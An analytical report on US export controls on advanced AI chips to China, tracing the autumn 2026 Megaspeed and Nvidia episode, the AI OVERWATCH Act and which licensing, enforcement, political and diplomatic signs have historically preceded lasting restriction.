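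They reply that Huawei cannot make enough good chips to take full advantage. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the OVERWATCH Act, cites former US official Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It also warns that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Actual deliveries were probably under 5 per cent of that. The smaller number BIS approved is a better guide to the risk. Khawam puts the allowance under the January rule at nearly 900,000 chips of H200 strength, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

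The two sides also disagree about who should decide. Sacks endorsed the complaint that the OVERWATCH Act would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Supporters want that constraint, so that a president can no longer trade the controls away at a summit. The ban would change little at first for Blackwell chips, since BIS already blocks their export to China. It would mainly stop Trump from offering them to Xi, and only temporarily. If he signed the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end around June 2028, before his term does.

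A statute could also disturb the truce. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy in Washington said in July that it firmly rejected the bills and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. If Congress passes the defence bill in December, Beijing will have to decide within weeks whether to extend its suspension of the rare earth controls. BIS could offer to delay the Affiliates Rule again, but it could not suspend an act of Congress.

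## Signs that restriction is returning

BIS can withdraw a permission without notice, so exporters have to judge from indirect signs whether it is about to. These signs come from licensing, enforcement, politics and diplomacy. In the cases since 1997, the most reliable sign was a restriction in defence bill text that negotiators from both chambers of Congress had agreed on. Large fines and long lists of newly blacklisted companies were poor guides. BIS issued both in 2025, the year Washington reopened chip sales to China.

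### Where each sign appears

| Group | Sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Approval rates | BIS's annual report, data released by congressional committees |
| Licensing | Processing times | Trade association surveys, press reports |
| Licensing | New conditions | Federal Register, company filings |
| Enforcement | Smuggling cases and fines | BIS and Justice Department announcements |
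| Enforcement | Entity List additions | BIS website, then the Federal Register |
| Politics | Press exposure | National newspapers |
| Politics | Disclosure of licensing data | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Politics | Bills attached to legislation that must pass | Published bill texts, reports on negotiations |
| Politics | Control passing to another agency | Acts of Congress, the wording of BIS announcements |
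| Diplomacy | Truce deadlines | Federal Register, China's commerce ministry |
| Diplomacy | Summits | Statements from both governments |
| Diplomacy | The other side's controls | China's commerce ministry |

Approval figures are published late. In August 2025, BIS's most recent ones covered fiscal year 2023, according to Malay Mail. Goel explains in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that a congressional committee can publish newer data, because ECRA lets it disclose licensing information if it decides that secrecy is "contrary to the national interest". But the approvals the House committee released in November 2026 ran only to 11 May, more than six months earlier.

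Processing times are more current but harder to interpret, because delays may mean that officials are undecided rather than strict. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 for the research institute CSIS, told WXXI News that the bureau's leaders had been unsure of the direction of policy since Trump and Xi met in October 2025. High staff turnover made the delays worse. Exporters were therefore waiting longest while Washington was loosening its chip controls.

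One licensing figure did show real tightening. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS granted only 16 new licences to supply Entity List companies between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. BIS approved 113 applications for Huawei alone in just over five months of 2020 and 2021.

Fines are easy to observe, but they concern past conduct. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, it fined the software company Cadence $95 million on 28 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia learned that it would get its H20 licences. In February 2026, a month after the H200 rule, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for shipments made in 2021 and 2022. Exporters could learn little from either fine about the next change in policy.

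Companies also receive fewer informal warnings than they used to. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry.

### Before the press reports of October 2026

Autumn 2026 is the best test of these signs, because Washington tightened its controls on several fronts within a few weeks. On 28 October, the day before the story broke, most public signs pointed away from restriction. BIS had eased controls on the UAE in July, and Washington had announced in September that the trade truce would continue. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters had reported in June that officials were holding back more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the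 memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid a clash with Beijing.

The main public sign of tightening was in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, as Kasanmascheff notes, and senators added it and two other chip bills to their defence bill in July.

Enforcement had been under way for much longer, mostly out of public view. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, grew out of an offshore unit that a Chinese gaming firm set up in 2023. It spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation of October 2025. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether the company was diverting chips to China. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, investigators asked Nvidia for its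 sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and officials inspected the company's site. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls, and the authorities have announced no charges against it.

BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List at any of these points. An investigation can stay open for two years without affecting what a company may buy.

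### From 29 October to 3 December 2026

On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies believed a Megaspeed executive was passing information to Beijing and had become close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China has called the accusation groundless. The most important detail for policy was that Trump had known for about a year and had not acted. Swan, Haberman and colleagues attribute this to his reluctance to disrupt Nvidia's sales or complicate trade with China, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*. Five days after the report, the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

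The report escalated a dispute inside the administration. On 5 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act against Megaspeed, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). In the Oval Office afterwards, Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China," but Trump approved them. In May and August, Trump had also approved action against suspected diversion, which the Commerce Department had not carried out. Lutnick again offered to come back with options.

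Caputo and Curi relied on six unnamed sources, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but later events fit their account. On 5 November, the day the President agreed to tighten other controls, BIS issued the rule that kept the Affiliates Rule suspended. Anyone following only the Federal Register would have seen the suspension but not the agreement to tighten.

The pressure grew over the next week. On 7 November the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, some of them linked to blacklisted firms or military suppliers. The *Korea Times* reports that the three bills' sponsors, from both parties, then called for adding them to the final defence bill, and that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House in January, promised to work for them.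 Huang resigned on 12 November.

On 16 November BIS released its rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The agency said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign of a split between departments. The national security adviser, Marco Rubio, had sided with Treasury Secretary Bessent on 5 November. Drafting had passed to the officials who wanted the controls, although BIS still decides licence applications under the rule.

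Eleven days is very little time to write a rule this complicated. Lawyers at National Law Review called the rule "long-awaited", and BIS had been considering limits on rented computing since at least February. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released its data on H200 licences on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Nvidia had announced its halt in shipments to China two days earlier, so the data cannot have caused it. The release gave the bills' supporters the names of approved buyers, including companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

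On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the listing took effect at once, with a 30-day allowance for goods in transit, and was due to be published in the Federal Register two days later. Nvidia had banned sales to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so listing the six related companies may matter more. Swan and colleagues had reported that companies once affiliated with the executive were still buying Nvidia chips in 2026.

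Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports a dispute over which goods the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former official, pointed out that the entries lack the footnote BIS normally uses to cover foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chips were made.

Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated on 23 November, answered questions from two House committees in private on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December. Senators from both parties attacked him at the public hearing. He told them he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.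 KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes his admission that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics."

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, gave the bills the last approval they needed shortly before he opened the hearing. The hearing was therefore the most visible event of the autumn, but it did not decide the bills' fate.

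### Signs that pointed the other way

On 20 November Bessent said that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed. "The proper chip restrictions are in place, and the remote access has been curtailed," he told CNBC, in remarks carried by WFTV. He had led the push for the November rule and for action against Megaspeed, so his statement suggests that even the stricter side of the administration did not want to end the H200 licences.

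The officials who had resisted also kept their jobs. Trump said the same day that he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick, whose department still decides licences. Jeffrey Kessler still headed BIS. Trump also pressed Nvidia's board to take back Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China.

The Entity listings were narrower than they looked, because BIS described the seven companies as being in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and did not list DeepSeek, CXMT or any of the other flagged companies whose listing it had been delaying. Listing a large company in China would be a much stronger sign that restriction is returning, because it would put the truce at risk.

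Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act lowered their aims even as the bill advanced. A version lawmakers circulated in November would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By early December, Bloomberg was reporting a proposed ban of at least 18 months.

The administration's actions tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries but left licensed sales to China unchanged. Congress was going further. On 5 December, Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* described members of both parties as rejecting Trump's cautious approach to Beijing.

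### From press report to legal change

Press reports about a company's dealings with China also set off the satellite law of 1998. The delays can be counted in days from the first *New York Times* story in each case:

| | 1998 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 4 April 1998 | 29 October 2026 |
| First formal step | House votes on 20 May, 46 days | BIS releases its rule on 16 November, 18 days |
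| First change in force | Satellite law on 15 March 1999, 345 days | BIS rule on 19 November, 21 days |
| Act of Congress signed | 17 October 1998, 196 days | None by 5 December, after 37 days |

Most of the difference comes from who acted. In 1998 President Clinton opposed returning satellite licensing to the State Department, so Congress had to pass a law. In 2026 the President had already approved new controls, and BIS could issue them without Congress. A fair comparison would be between the two statutes. If Trump signed a defence bill containing the chip provisions on 31 December, Congress would have taken 63 days, about a third of the time it needed in 1998.

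In 2026, senators had also added the bills to the defence package more than three months before the story broke. In 1998, by Kan's account, the House added its satellite provisions 46 days after the story broke. The 1998 reports led Congress to take up the issue, whereas the 2026 reports made a nearly finished package harder to oppose.

The length of the wait for the BIS rule in 2026 also depends on which report starts the count. Counting from the newspaper's Megaspeed investigation of October 2025, the wait was between 384 and 414 days, longer than in 1998. That investigation mostly concerned smuggling, and Trump still offered the H200 to China two months later. The October 2026 report added an intelligence angle and came just before an election.

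### False alarms

Washington stopped Nvidia's H20 sales by letter in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Nvidia's large write-off and officials' insistence that the chip was not up for discussion had wrongly suggested that the restriction would last.

A few weeks before that letter, BIS had added about 80 companies to the Entity List, more than 50 of them based in China, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. They included six subsidiaries of Inspur, a leading Chinese cloud and data company, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. By July, it was clear that the listings and the letter had not started a long campaign. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued that September, lasted 42 days before BIS suspended it under the truce.

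Bills in Congress also gave false signs that restriction was returning. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it in December. Shortly before they did, on 4 December, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required BIS to refuse licences, for at least 30 months, for any chip stronger than those already allowed. Four days later Trump announced the H200 sales. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) explains that the senators acted because they expected the administration to approve more exports. A new bill can therefore be evidence that its sponsors expect controls to loosen.

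In 2025 the administration gave up most of these restrictions in talks with China, and BIS could restore or remove them without Congress. BIS can also change the November 2026 rule without Congress, and it released the rule while Trump and Xi were holding talks around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Officials call this rule a security measure, but they said much the same about the H20, so the rule may still be negotiated away.

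### Which signs came before lasting restriction

The table below counts a sign as correct if the next real change in what exporters could ship was a restriction that lasted at least a year. It includes only cases with a known outcome, so the events of autumn 2026 are listed separately, except for the truce deadline that passed in November. The order is a rough guide because each row has only one to four cases.

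| Sign | Earlier cases | Correct | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction in defence bill text agreed by both chambers | 1997, 1998, 2012 | 3 of 3 | Reported on 4 December, text not released |
| Stricter departments take over the control | 1998 | 1 of 1 | In part, 16 November |
| Congress releases licensing data | Huawei, before 2024 | 1 of 1 | 19 November |
| National press exposes a company's conduct | 1998, October 2025 | 1 of 2 | 29 October |
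| Licensing slows or stops | Satellites in 2000, all goods in 2025 | 1 of 2 | Waits of over a year by August |
| BIS writes to individual companies | 2022, April 2025 | 1 of 2 | Unknown, because letters are private |
| An expiry date arrives | 1994, 2001, 2020, November 2026 | 2 of 4 | Extended to 10 January 2027 |
| Restriction in one chamber's defence bill | Two in 1998, one each in 2018 and 2025 | 1 of 4 | In the Senate's bill since July |
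| Many Entity List additions, or large fines | Both in 2025 | 0 of 2 | 23 November |

The expiry row makes deadlines look like a slightly more reliable sign of returning restriction than they are, because the table counts only the last expiry date. BIS renewed Huawei's temporary licence several times before letting it lapse in 2020.

Diplomatic signs other than deadlines do not fit the table, but they have mostly pointed towards loosening. White House staff proposed easing satellite controls while preparing for the 1998 summit with China, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after the October 2025 summit. New Chinese controls, such as those on rare earths that month, can also be a sign of loosening, because Beijing can offer to lift them in exchange.

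The most reliable sign is also the last to appear. On 17 September 1998, negotiators agreed to move satellite licensing, 30 days before the President signed the act. Congress released licensing figures on Huawei more than a year before BIS revoked any licences. Those figures gave suppliers far more time, but suppliers could not tell from them when the revocations would come.

Exporters also can't predict from legislation what BIS will do on its own. An exporter who watched only the defence bill in 2026 would have missed the November rule, which took effect three days after BIS released it.
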